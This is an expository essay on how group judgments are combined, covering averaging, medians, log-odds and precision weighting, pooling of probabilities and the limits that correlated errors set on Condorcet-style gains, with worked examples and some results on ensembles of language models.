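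Reia and Fontanari (*Wisdom of crowds*, 2020) compared average forecasts with individual ones in 8,650 cases from a long-running survey of professional economists. The average beat most of the forecasters in 66.8% of cases and all of them in only 1.7%. Reia and Fontanari then simulated forecasters whose estimates had the same spread but were independent and centred on the true value. The simulated average beat most members in 99.8% of cases and all of them in 16.3%. They conclude that the real forecasts were biased, but their test cannot distinguish a lasting bias from a one-time error shared by all the forecasters, such as a recession nobody foresaw, which would make every forecast for that quarter too high.

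### Why the average beats the average member

One guarantee needs no assumption about independence or bias. Let the true value be T, the estimates x₁ to xₙ and their mean M. Each person's error can be split into two parts:

xᵢ − T = (xᵢ − M) + (M − T).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives the average of (xᵢ − M)², plus (M − T)², plus 2(M − T) times the average of (xᵢ − M). The last term is zero because deviations from a mean always cancel. Rearranging,

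(M − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − M)².

The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Researchers call this the diversity prediction theorem or, in machine learning, the ambiguity decomposition. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for weighted averages too.

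Suppose three people estimate the weight of the 100 kg crate at 101, 104 and 113 kg. Their mean is 106 kg. Their squared errors are 1, 16 and 169, which average 62. Their squared distances from the mean are 25, 4 and 49, which average 26. The mean is off by 6 kg, so its squared error is 36, which equals 62 − 26.

| Estimates (kg) | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
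| 101, 104, 113 | 62 | 26 | 36 |
| 91, 104, 108 | 53.7 | 52.7 | 1 |
| 101, 104, 131 | 326 | 182 | 144 |

The spread can't be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. But the mean can still be less accurate than the best member, and even than most members. In the first row, two of the three people were closer than the mean. In one of the forecasts that Reia and Fontanari studied, 85% of the 39 economists beat the average, because four had made wildly wrong estimates that pulled it away from the true value. In the second row, some estimates are too low and others too high, so the errors largely cancel and the mean is closer than any single estimate.

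The identity does not prove that more diverse groups make smaller errors. A change in the spread usually changes the members' average squared error as well, as *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues in criticising that reading. In the third row, one person's estimate is much worse than in the first. The spread is seven times as large, but the average squared error has risen by more than the spread has, so the mean's squared error is four times as large. Among the economists, a wider spread went with somewhat larger errors in the average.

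Disagreement between members is useful when they are about equally accurate. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five AI forecasts on 113 yes-or-no questions about world events. The best combination drew on four models. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy by itself, but leaving it out lowered the combination's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because they made similar forecasts. The researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions, so these effect sizes are rough.

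The guarantee also depends on how bad errors of different sizes are. It holds for squared error. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (Laan, Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2017) points out that it also holds for other measures in which each further unit of error is at least as bad as the one before. It can fail if being slightly wrong is as bad as being very wrong. For example, if half of a group believes that a safe's code is 10 and the other half believes that it is 20, trying the average of 15 is worse than trying the answer of a member picked at random.

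### Galton's ox and the median

The best-known example of averaging comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed the 787 legible entries. He used the median, the middle estimate when all are put in order, because a majority of entrants would consider any other figure too high or too low. He reported a median of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198.

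Both figures were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean, which Galton published later after a reader asked about it, matched the ox's weight exactly, as did the single winning entry out of 787. The median was 11 pounds too high, and judging from Galton's table, roughly one entrant in nine came closer than the median did.

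The entries had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. If they were independent and unbiased, their mean would have a standard deviation of 62/√787, or about 2 pounds, so the theory predicts a very accurate mean, though the exact match was lucky. Many entrants were butchers and farmers, and a crowd that knew less about cattle might have shared a large bias. Kao, Hartnett and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, found that when people estimate how many objects they see, the mean tends to be too high and the median too low. This can happen when most people guess too low but a few very high guesses pull up the mean.

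Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend Condorcet's theorem to the median. They assume that members judge independently and have the same pattern of errors. Each member must have a less than 50% chance of overestimating the true value and a less than 50% chance of underestimating it. The probability that the median is exactly right then never falls as the group grows (again in odd numbers), and it approaches 1.

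Members can meet this condition even if they are rarely right. Suppose each person is too low 45% of the time, too high 45% of the time and exactly right 10% of the time. The median is too high or too low only if a majority of members err in that direction. Such a majority is unlikely in a large group, for the same reason that Condorcet's majorities are rarely wrong. The median is exactly right about 27% of the time with 11 people and 69% with 101. The condition requires some chance of being exactly right, so it suits answers on a scale with steps, such as grades or weights to the nearest ten pounds.

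Dietrich and List consider these assumptions very unrealistic, chiefly because people share evidence that sometimes misleads them all. They prove a second theorem for members who are only more often competent than not. In this theorem, larger groups are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but accuracy levels off below 1 as the group grows.

The median also resists outliers. If one visitor had guessed a million pounds, the mean would have more than doubled, while the median would have moved by about a pound at most. The median gives members less reason to exaggerate, too. Suppose five committee members think a project will take 10, 12, 15, 18 and 20 weeks. The mean and median are both 15. If the person who believes 18 says 50 instead, the mean rises to 21.4 but the median stays at 15. That person can move the median only by giving a figure below 15, which would push it further from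 18.

If errors follow a bell curve, the median of a large group is only as precise as the mean of a group about 36% smaller. The mean is therefore the better choice unless the group needs the median's protection against wild or dishonest answers. Applying either one separately to several connected quantities can produce figures that contradict one another.

### When noisy voters reveal more

More reliable voters usually make a more reliable group, but there are exceptions. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) describes two kinds of expert who advise on whether to buy or sell a share. Each expert privately sees a good or a bad signal. After a good signal the price has a 40% chance of rising, and after a bad one it has no chance. Mia, who is perfectly rational, therefore says "sell" in both cases. She is right 75% of the time, but a hundred experts like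 her would all say "sell" too, so the group would be no more reliable than she is alone.

John is more likely to choose the better option the more it is worth, but he sometimes chooses the worse one. If buying has an expected value of v, he says "buy" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5v)). That probability is 27% after a good signal (v = −0.2) and less than 1% after a bad one (v = −1). He is right only about 71% of the time, but when he says "buy" he has almost certainly seen a good signal.

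The example's figures imply that about 27 out of 100 Johns will say "buy" if the price will rise, and about 14 if it will fall. Someone who knew this could usually tell the two cases apart and do better than any number of Mias. A majority vote would not help here, because most Johns say "sell" either way. Huang and colleagues prove that in some other cases, with three or more experts, even a majority vote of noisy experts beats the best possible use of perfectly rational ones. They also show that when experts are noisy enough and the combiner does not know how informative their signals are, majority voting is the rule that limits the worst possible loss.

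They tested the idea on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, by changing its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. One test asked which of two boxes a coloured ball had come from, and the other used 500 multiple-choice mathematics questions. A single answer was slightly better at temperature 0, where the model gives nearly the same answer every time. When three or five answers were put to a vote, temperatures of 0.5 and 1 did better. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that randomness revealed hidden information, because voting can't correct errors when the answers are nearly identical.

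Noise helps Mia's colleagues only because they must answer "buy" or "sell". If each Mia could say whether she put the chance of a rise at 40% or at zero, she would reveal her signal completely, and John's mistakes would no longer be an advantage.

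## How much should each member count?

Weaker members can outvote an expert only if the group gives their votes enough weight. The harm a weak member does to a pooled answer therefore depends on how much weight the group gives that member.

### Weighting estimates by precision

Suppose three people independently estimate the weight of a crate, without bias and with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 5 kg. Their variances are 1, 1 and 25, so the plain average has a variance of 27/9 = 3, which is three times the variance of either good member's estimate.

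To find better weights, let the members' weights c₁ to cₙ add up to 1. The variance of the weighted average is then

c₁²σ₁² + c₂²σ₂² + … + cₙ²σₙ².

Adding a small amount ε to one member's weight raises this sum by about 2cᵢσᵢ²ε, and taking ε from another member lowers it by about 2cⱼσⱼ²ε. At the minimum no such transfer helps, so cσ² must be the same for everyone. Each weight is therefore proportional to 1/σ², the member's precision. With these weights the variance comes to

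1/(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₙ²),

which means that the precision of the weighted average is the sum of the members' precisions. In the example, 1 + 1 + 0.04 = 2.04, and the variance is 1/2.04 = 0.49.

| Weights | Variance of the group's estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (plain average) | 3.00 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 (a rough guess) | 1.32 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 (drop the third person) | 0.50 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 (precision weights) | 0.49 |

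A member with the right weight can't make the group less precise, since every precision is positive, though the third person here adds very little. The weights don't have to be exact. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) reports a proof that if estimates are independent and unbiased, any weights between the equal and ideal ones beat the plain average. The rough guess in the table more than halves the variance.

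### Weighting votes by log-odds

When a team votes between two answers, the best weight for each member's vote is the logarithm of that member's odds of being right. Nitzan and Paroush proved this rule in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman (1984) set it out in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. The rule assumes that members err independently and that both answers are equally likely before anyone votes.

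The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Someone who is right with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by the voter's odds, and each vote against it divides them. A, B and C, who are right with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, have odds of 9, 4 and 1.5. If A says yes while B and C say no, the odds in favour of yes are 9/(4 × 1.5) = 1.5, or a 60% chance, so the group should follow A over B and C.

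Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the calculation becomes a vote with weights

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

A's weight is 2.20, which is more than B's and C's weights combined (1.39 + 0.41 = 1.80). For members who are right with probability 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. Any two of them outweigh the third, so the best rule is an ordinary majority vote. It is right with probability 0.392 + 0.336 + 0.098 = 0.826, compared with 0.8 for the best member alone.

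Other groups need something in between. In Shapley and Grofman's example, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong member alone. With log-odds weights, the two strong members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't, which raises reliability to 92.7%. Many other weights would produce the same decisions, including a third of the vote for each strong member and a ninth for each of the others.

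A member's weight depends only on that member's own reliability, but the influence that weight gives depends on the rest of the group. In a group with reliabilities of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, the third member should decide alone. If the first member's reliability rises to 0.65, majority vote becomes the best rule, although the third member's weight hasn't changed. A member who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so the group should count that person's yes as a no.

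The best rule also depends on the stakes and on how likely each answer was from the start. If one answer was more likely, the rule adds its initial log-odds to the total like an extra vote. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) extends the theorem to decision makers with their own preferences and biases, whose best rule may require more than a simple majority. A hospital board that considers a wrong approval much worse than a wrong refusal could reasonably require two-thirds of the weighted vote.

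### Track records and small crowds

In practice, a group has to estimate how reliable its members are. It can look at their track records, but Martini and Sprenger warn that past success is informative only if the old questions resemble the new one. If an economist with a good record on inflation and a political scientist with a good record on geopolitics both forecast China's growth over the next 50 years, it isn't clear whose record is more relevant.

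Roger Cooke, who studies expert judgment, weights experts by their scores on a quiz. For example, engineers assessing the risks of a nuclear plant first answer "seed questions" about its components and materials, to which only the organiser knows the answers. The organiser still has to assume that people who do well on the seed questions will do well on the real one.

Track records are also often short, and weights calculated from a few lucky answers can be worse than equal weights. Suppose two members make independent, unbiased estimates with variances v and w, and the best weight for the first member is c\*. If the group uses a weight of c instead, the variance exceeds its minimum by

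(v + w)(c − c\*)².

Equal weighting sets c at 0.5, so weights from a track record do better only if they usually fall closer to c\* than 0.5 does. With variances of 1 and 1.5, c\* is 0.6, and even perfect weights would only lower the variance from 0.625 to 0.6. If errors follow a bell curve, the group would need about 22 past estimates from each member before calculated weights beat equal ones. With variances of 1 and 25, c\* is 0.96 and a handful of past estimates would be enough.

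Precision weights can also do worse than equal weights when a precise member is biased. Ruth's estimates of the 100 kg crate were sixteen times as precise as Tom's unbiased ones, but 10 kg too high on average. Precision weights would give her sixteen times Tom's weight, and the expected squared error would be 92, compared with 42 for the plain average of their estimates. Weighting each member in inverse proportion to their average squared error, which includes the effect of bias, would lower it slightly further, to 40.

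Equal weights are safer when members are of similar ability, when records are short and when the precise members may be biased. J. Scott Armstrong's handbook of forecasting, which Martini and Sprenger quote, recommends equal weights unless there is strong evidence for unequal ones. A 1989 review by Robert Clemen found equal weights accurate for many kinds of forecast, but Armstrong noted that the studies in that review did not use knowledge about the subject of the forecast. The case for unequal weights is stronger for technical questions on which most people have no useful information, such as the maximum intake temperature of a particular gas turbine.

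A small selected crowd is a compromise between equal and calculated weights. In 2014 Mannes, Soll and Larrick recommended ranking people by past accuracy and taking the plain average of about the top five. The group only has to separate good judges from poor ones, which needs less data than measuring how good each one is. In the crate example, dropping the third person gives a variance of 0.50, almost as low as the ideal 0.49. Averaging several high scorers is also safer than relying on one, who may have been lucky.

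According to *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, the best large forecasting groups balance accuracy against diversity, so a somewhat less accurate forecaster can be worth including if their errors differ from everyone else's.

### Estimating competence without an answer key

When there are no past answers to mark, the members' agreement with one another can still show how reliable they are. Suppose A, B and C independently answer a long list of yes-or-no questions. A member who answers correctly with probability p has skill a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two members agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they agree on a share q of the questions, 2q − 1 equals the product of their skills.

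With reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, A and B will agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The three products are therefore 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, which is the square of A's skill. A's skill is 0.8 and A's reliability 0.9, and nobody has had to mark an answer. (A skill of −0.8 would fit equally well, so the group must also assume that A is better than chance.)

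A simpler method is to score people by how often they agree with the majority. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) compares this to marking a true-false exam without an answer key. A, B and C would agree with their own majority 88%, 86% and 70% of the time. The ranking is correct, but C's score is higher than C's actual accuracy of 60% because C's own vote helps form the majority. This distortion matters less in a larger group.

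The Dawid-Skene model, proposed in 1979, refines the idea. A typical version provisionally treats the majority answers as correct and estimates how often each member mistakes one answer for another. It then uses these estimates to weight the votes, which produces a better set of answers, and repeats the process until the estimates barely change. Because the model keeps separate error rates for each answer, it can correct for a doctor who diagnoses a disease too readily but rarely misses it.

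All these methods treat agreement as a sign of competence, so two members who learned the same false facts will agree often and score too highly.

Prelec and colleagues introduced the surprisingly popular method in 2017 for questions that most people get wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the group chooses the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose 65% of a group think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and they expect 85% of people to agree. The other 35% know that it is Canberra, but they expect 70% to say Sydney. On average, the group predicts that about 80% will say Sydney, but only 65% do. Canberra is therefore more popular than predicted, so the method selects the correct answer. It works because people who know the truth often know about the popular error too, while those who make the error don't realise it.

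### Weighted votes among language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted several of these ideas to language models. Their Optimal Weight rule extends log-odds weights to questions with K possible answers. A model that is right with probability p gets a weight of

ln[(K − 1)p/(1 − p)].

With four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time and gets a weight of zero, while one that is right 40% of the time gets a positive weight. Ai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate on average if the models err independently and each is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. If all the models are equally accurate, as when one model answers the same question several times, the best rule is an ordinary vote.

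They also tested a version of the surprisingly popular method. They used past answers to calculate how often one model gives a certain answer when another does, instead of asking models for predictions. This version did worse than majority voting. If two models always answer yes-or-no questions correctly and two others guess, the vote will sometimes split two against two. When it does, the reliable pair's agreement is unsurprising because they always agree, so the method discounts their votes and picks the wrong answer.

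Ai and colleagues' other new rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, reverses the comparison. It calculates how common an answer would have been if the other models had answered differently. If one of the reliable models had answered no, the other would never have answered yes, so the rule counts their shared yes as strong evidence. It gets the two-against-two split right, whereas a majority vote would have to break the tie at random.

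For their main tests, the researchers combined GPT-4o with three smaller models from other families. They used three sets of questions: which of two AI responses is better (UltraFeedback), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), and which women would drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers in India (ARMMAN). The rules could not use the correct answers, so for Optimal Weight the researchers estimated each model's accuracy from how often the models agreed.

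| Percentage correct | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.21 | 89.32 | 85.24 |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 73.26 | 90.01 | 85.78 |
| Optimal Weight | 73.66 | 90.37 | 85.78 |
| Best single model | 73.14 | 91.02 | 85.32 |

Optimal Weight's gains over majority voting are small, partly because the rule matters only when models disagree. The models disagreed on 31% of the MMLU questions, and on those questions Optimal Weight was right about 3.4 percentage points more often than majority voting. Across 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models, one version of Optimal Weight beat majority voting in 98% of comparisons.

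On MMLU, however, the best single model beat every combination. Optimal Weight cannot do worse than the best member if the weights are exact and the errors are independent, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed. Ai and colleagues extend their proofs to questions of varying difficulty, where models tend to fail together on the hard ones. But they still assume that the models answer any particular question independently, which is doubtful for models that learned from much of the same text. The models tested are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the comparison between rules is more useful than the scores.

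### Pooling probabilities

Members may report probabilities instead of plain answers. The simplest way to combine these is linear averaging, which turns forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.7. Geometric pooling multiplies the members' probabilities for each outcome, takes the nth root for n members, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 have odds of 9 and 1, whose geometric mean is 3, so the pooled probability is 0.75.

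Both rules combine two forecasts of 0.8 into 0.8, which can be too cautious. Suppose two doctors each start with even odds that a patient has a disease, and each runs a different, independent test. Each ends up at a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, so each test has multiplied the odds by 4. Together the tests multiply the odds by 16, so the doctors should be 16/17, or about 94%, sure.

| Two forecasts | Linear average | Geometric pooling | Independent evidence, even prior odds |
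|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Extremizing moves a pooled forecast away from 0.5 to make up for this caution. One way is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. For the two doctors the right power is 2, which turns odds of 4 into odds of 16. If both had read the same test result, the right power would be 1, and extremizing would make them overconfident. The right amount of extremizing also depends on how common the disease is. If 80% of such patients have it, two doctors who say 0.8 have learned nothing from their tests, and together they should still say 0.8.

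### The case against averaging credences

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, object to linear averaging for a different reason. A group that uses it can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money, even if every member is consistent.

In one example, the board of Acme Corp is considering an anvil factory and a balloon factory. Half the board gives anvils a 2/3 chance of success and balloons 1/3, and the other half believes the reverse. Everyone thinks the two outcomes are independent. The board bets according to its members' average credence (degree of belief).

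A stockbroker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both halves put the chance of this at 5/9, so the bet is worth about $20,560 and the board accepts. A year later anvils fail. The stockbroker now offers a bet that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if balloons fail too. The average credence in this is 1/2, so the bet is worth $18,500 and the board accepts again. It has paid $38,000 in total and will get back $37,000 whatever happens to balloons. If anvils had succeeded, a similar second bet would have led to the same loss.

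The board loses because averaging credences and then updating gives a different result from updating and then averaging. Before the anvil result, the board's average credences implied that if anvils failed, balloons would have a 5/9 chance of success. After the failure, the members updated their own credences and the new average was 1/2. The first figure is higher because the members who were pessimistic about anvils, and so forecast better, were also the optimists about balloons. A fixed average doesn't give them more weight for the better forecast. If the board had raised their share of the weight from 1/2 to 2/3 after the anvil result, its credence in balloons would have been 5/9 and it would have refused the second bet.

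Geometric pooling avoids the problem without changing the weights, because it gives the same result whether the members update before or after they pool. But it gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so the board's credence that exactly one factory will succeed is 1/2, although every member's is 5/9. The board therefore turns down a first bet that all its members favour. Russell and colleagues prove that for two people, every rule that treats them alike and gives the same result in either order must sometimes depart from a probability on which they agree. Geometric pooling also gives each member a veto, because a single credence of zero makes the group's credence zero.

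How much this matters depends on what the group is for. A company that makes many linked bets needs a consistent policy, but a panel that gives one forecast and then disbands has little to fear from the stockbroker and may reasonably care more about accuracy.

Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* that both kinds of averaging use too little information. Suppose Ahmed has seen 100 tosses of a coin, 30 of them heads, and Beatrice has seen 10 tosses, 3 of them heads. Both estimate the chance of heads at 0.3, so their average is also 0.3. But if the next ten tosses all came up heads, the observed share of heads would rise to 40/110 (36%) on Ahmed's evidence and to 13/20 (65%) on Beatrice's. The average of 0.3 does not show how far the group should revise its estimate after those tosses.

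Their "evidence-first" method pools the observations and calculates the group's credence from the total. If Ahmed and Beatrice saw different tosses, together they have 33 heads in 110 tosses. If they saw some of the same tosses, the group counts those only once. Evidence adds up to the same total in any order, so with this method, too, the group reaches the same credence whether it pools before or after updating.

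Overlap also matters for the two doctors. Suppose each doctor's odds of 4 came from a shared examination that doubled the odds and a private test that doubled them again. Together they have one examination and two tests, so the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and the probability is 89%. Their two forecasts of 0.8 can therefore justify a group credence of 80% if they share all their evidence, 89% if they share only the examination, or 94% if they share none.

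The method requires members to list their evidence, which an experienced doctor with a hunch may be unable to do. When the evidence is unavailable, Babic and colleagues use the method only to judge which group credences would be reasonable. The method also offers less help to people who have seen the same evidence and still disagree about what it means, because pooling their evidence would add nothing new.

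## How far do shared errors limit what numbers can add?

Two doctors who read the same test result know less between them than two who ran separate tests. Similarly, votes and estimates add less when they rest on the same information. Condorcet's theorem assumes that members are right or wrong independently, but members of real groups usually have something in common that leads them to the same mistakes.

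### Why people who never meet make the same mistakes

Members' errors can be dependent even when a secret ballot stops members from influencing one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and forbids them to communicate. If the published figures make the banks look much healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will wrongly predict growth. If one economist is wrong, it is more likely that the figures were misleading, and so that the others are wrong too.

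Shared theories correlate the members' errors, just as shared figures do. Something unrelated to the question can also do this, such as weather that gives the whole panel headaches. The correlation is usually positive. Engineers call the same problem common-cause failure, where a single event disables both a machine and its backup.

Dietrich and Spiekermann build on a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If two events tend to occur together but neither affects the other, they have a common cause, and they become independent once we hold that cause fixed. If we already know that the economists all had the same misleading figures, used the same theories and had headaches, learning that one of them made a mistake doesn't help us predict whether another did.

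### The effective number of members

We write each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every member is right with probability p, the variance of one vote is v = p(1 − p). The error correlation ρ (rho) is the covariance between two members' votes divided by v. It is 0 if the members are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. If two members are each right 75% of the time, they are both wrong on about 6% of questions when they are independent and about 12% when their error correlation is 0.3.

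The variance of the total number of correct votes is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of members:

nv + n(n − 1)ρv.

The share of correct votes is this total divided by n, so its variance is

v[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

With m independent members, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of members:

m = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the correlation between members' errors is 0.3, eight members count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent members. As the group grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so at 0.3 no group counts as more than about 3.3 independent members.

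| Actual members | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The formula also applies to numerical estimates. Tom's estimates of the 100 kg crate had a variance of 64, and the average of sixteen independent people like him had a variance of 4. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average would be 22, and adding more people could never bring it below 0.3 × 64 = 19.2. On any one crate, the part of the error that everyone shares acts like a bias.

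*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of nine AI judges, models that grade other models' work. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. Five judges would have counted as 2.0, at just over half the cost. The panel never did better than its best judge, and when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

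### What pairwise correlation leaves open

The effective number describes how much the share of correct votes varies, whereas a majority's reliability depends on how often that share exceeds one half. Groups with the same effective number can therefore differ in reliability. In *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Kaniovski (2008) shows by how much, calculating the lowest and highest reliability possible for a majority of three voters who are each right 75% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between every pair.

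| Voters who are right | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Exactly two | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Exactly one | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Majority right | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

In every column, the three voters make an average of 0.75 errors per question in total, and two errors are enough to lose a question. In the lowest case, every lost question has exactly two errors, so as many questions as possible are lost. In the highest case, every lost question has three errors, one more than needed. The effective number is 2.1 in both cases, yet the majority is worse than a single voter in the lowest case and better than three independent voters in the highest.

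If all three had to be right, correlation would raise their success rate from 42% to between 45% and 55%. Correlation also helps in other conjunctive tasks, where the team succeeds only if every member does.

Calculating a single figure for the majority requires an assumption about how all three voters err together. If the votes depend on each other only in pairs, the majority in this example is right 78.8% of the time, and Kaniovski proves that under this assumption more positive correlation makes a competent majority less reliable. If the pattern of votes is instead as close to independence as the correlations allow, the majority is right 84.4% of the time, and he proves that correlation then has no effect.

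The range can be much wider in a large group. *Bounds on the Competence of a Homogeneous Jury* (Zaigraev and Kaniovski, 2009) finds that a large jury of only moderately competent members may do worse than a coin toss when the correlations are unknown. For example, 101 people could each be right 60% of the time if they were all right on about a fifth of questions and split 51 to 50 in favor of the wrong answer on the rest. Their majority would be right only about a fifth of the time. Few real groups would behave like this, but a correlation figure alone doesn't rule out a less extreme case.

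### Sound and misleading evidence

Modeling the common cause itself is more informative. Suppose every member of a group studies the same evidence, which is sound 90% of the time and misleading otherwise. Each member is right 80% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading. Given the evidence, the members' errors are independent. A single member is therefore right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

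| Members | Majority right, sound evidence | Majority right, misleading evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.828 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.897 |
| 19 | 0.998 | 0.03 | 0.902 |
| 101 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.900 |

Like the large majority in Liu's example, a huge crowd is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it isn't, so its reliability is 0.9. Most of the gain comes from the first eleven members. If members were better at reading sound evidence, and were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, a smaller group could reach this level, but the limit would stay the same. Better evidence would raise the limit, so if the evidence were sound 95% of the time, the crowd would be right 95% of the time.

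The correlation in this example is only 0.12. (The covariance between two members is the variance of their shared chance of being right, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0225, and one vote has a variance of 0.1875.) The effective number therefore cannot exceed 8.3. A majority of nine independent members, each right 75% of the time, would be right about 95% of the time, so someone who relied on the effective number would be too optimistic about this crowd.

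The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a conditional jury theorem meant to preserve Condorcet's conclusion by holding the common causes fixed. It assumes that, whatever the relevant facts turn out to be, members are independent given those facts and each is more likely to be right than wrong. The majority's reliability then rises towards 1 as the group grows, as in the original theorem.

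The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. For members to be independent, "the facts" must include every common cause, such as whether the witnesses are lying or the laboratory made a mistake. But then some of the possible facts are misleading, and members who face them are more likely to be wrong than right. If the facts include less, it is more plausible that members are always competent, but the common causes left out make their errors correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann regard independence as the weak point in Condorcet's argument. It implies that an electorate of 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time is practically infallible, and Dietrich and Spiekermann don't believe that real electorates are.

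Dietrich and Spiekermann replace the assumption of constant competence with a tendency to competence. Members' chance of being right may vary from problem to problem, but it must exceed 1/2 by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For instance, a 70% chance must be at least as common as a 30% chance. Members must also all have the same chance on any given problem and be independent given its common causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups are then at least as reliable as smaller ones. A problem is easy if members are more likely to be right than wrong, and neutral if they are equally likely to be either. As the group grows, its reliability approaches the probability that a problem is easy plus half the probability that it is neutral, so even large groups remain fallible if some problems are not easy.

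The group in the table just misses the condition because its members sometimes have a 30% chance of being right but never a 70% chance, so its reliability peaks slightly above 0.9 before falling to 0.9. If members were right 20% of the time on misleading evidence, the 80% cases would balance the 20% cases, and reliability would rise to 0.9 without passing it.

Failing to meet the condition can do much more harm. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, half of all problems are easy, with members right 99% of the time, and half are slightly misleading, with members right 49% of the time. One member is right on 74% of problems overall, but the majority in a very large group is right only on the easy half. The tendency to competence is therefore a substantial assumption. A group needs some idea of how often its questions are misleading before it can count on more members making it more accurate.

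### When a large crowd still finds the truth

Some correlated groups become almost infallible as they grow. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a suitable voting rule converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters' errors shrinks towards zero as the population grows. The proof also requires that voters' expected votes favour the right answer by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero, and that the variance of individual votes stays bounded. The result covers averages and votes among many options as well as yes-or-no majorities.

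Suppose 5,000 people live in 1,000 households of five, and everyone in a household always votes the same way. The correlation within a household is 1, but most pairs of people live in different households and vote independently. The 5,000 people therefore count as 1,000 independent voters, and adding households raises this number without limit. If all 5,000 instead rely on one broadcaster, each new voter is correlated with everyone else, so the average covariance does not shrink and adding voters soon stops helping.

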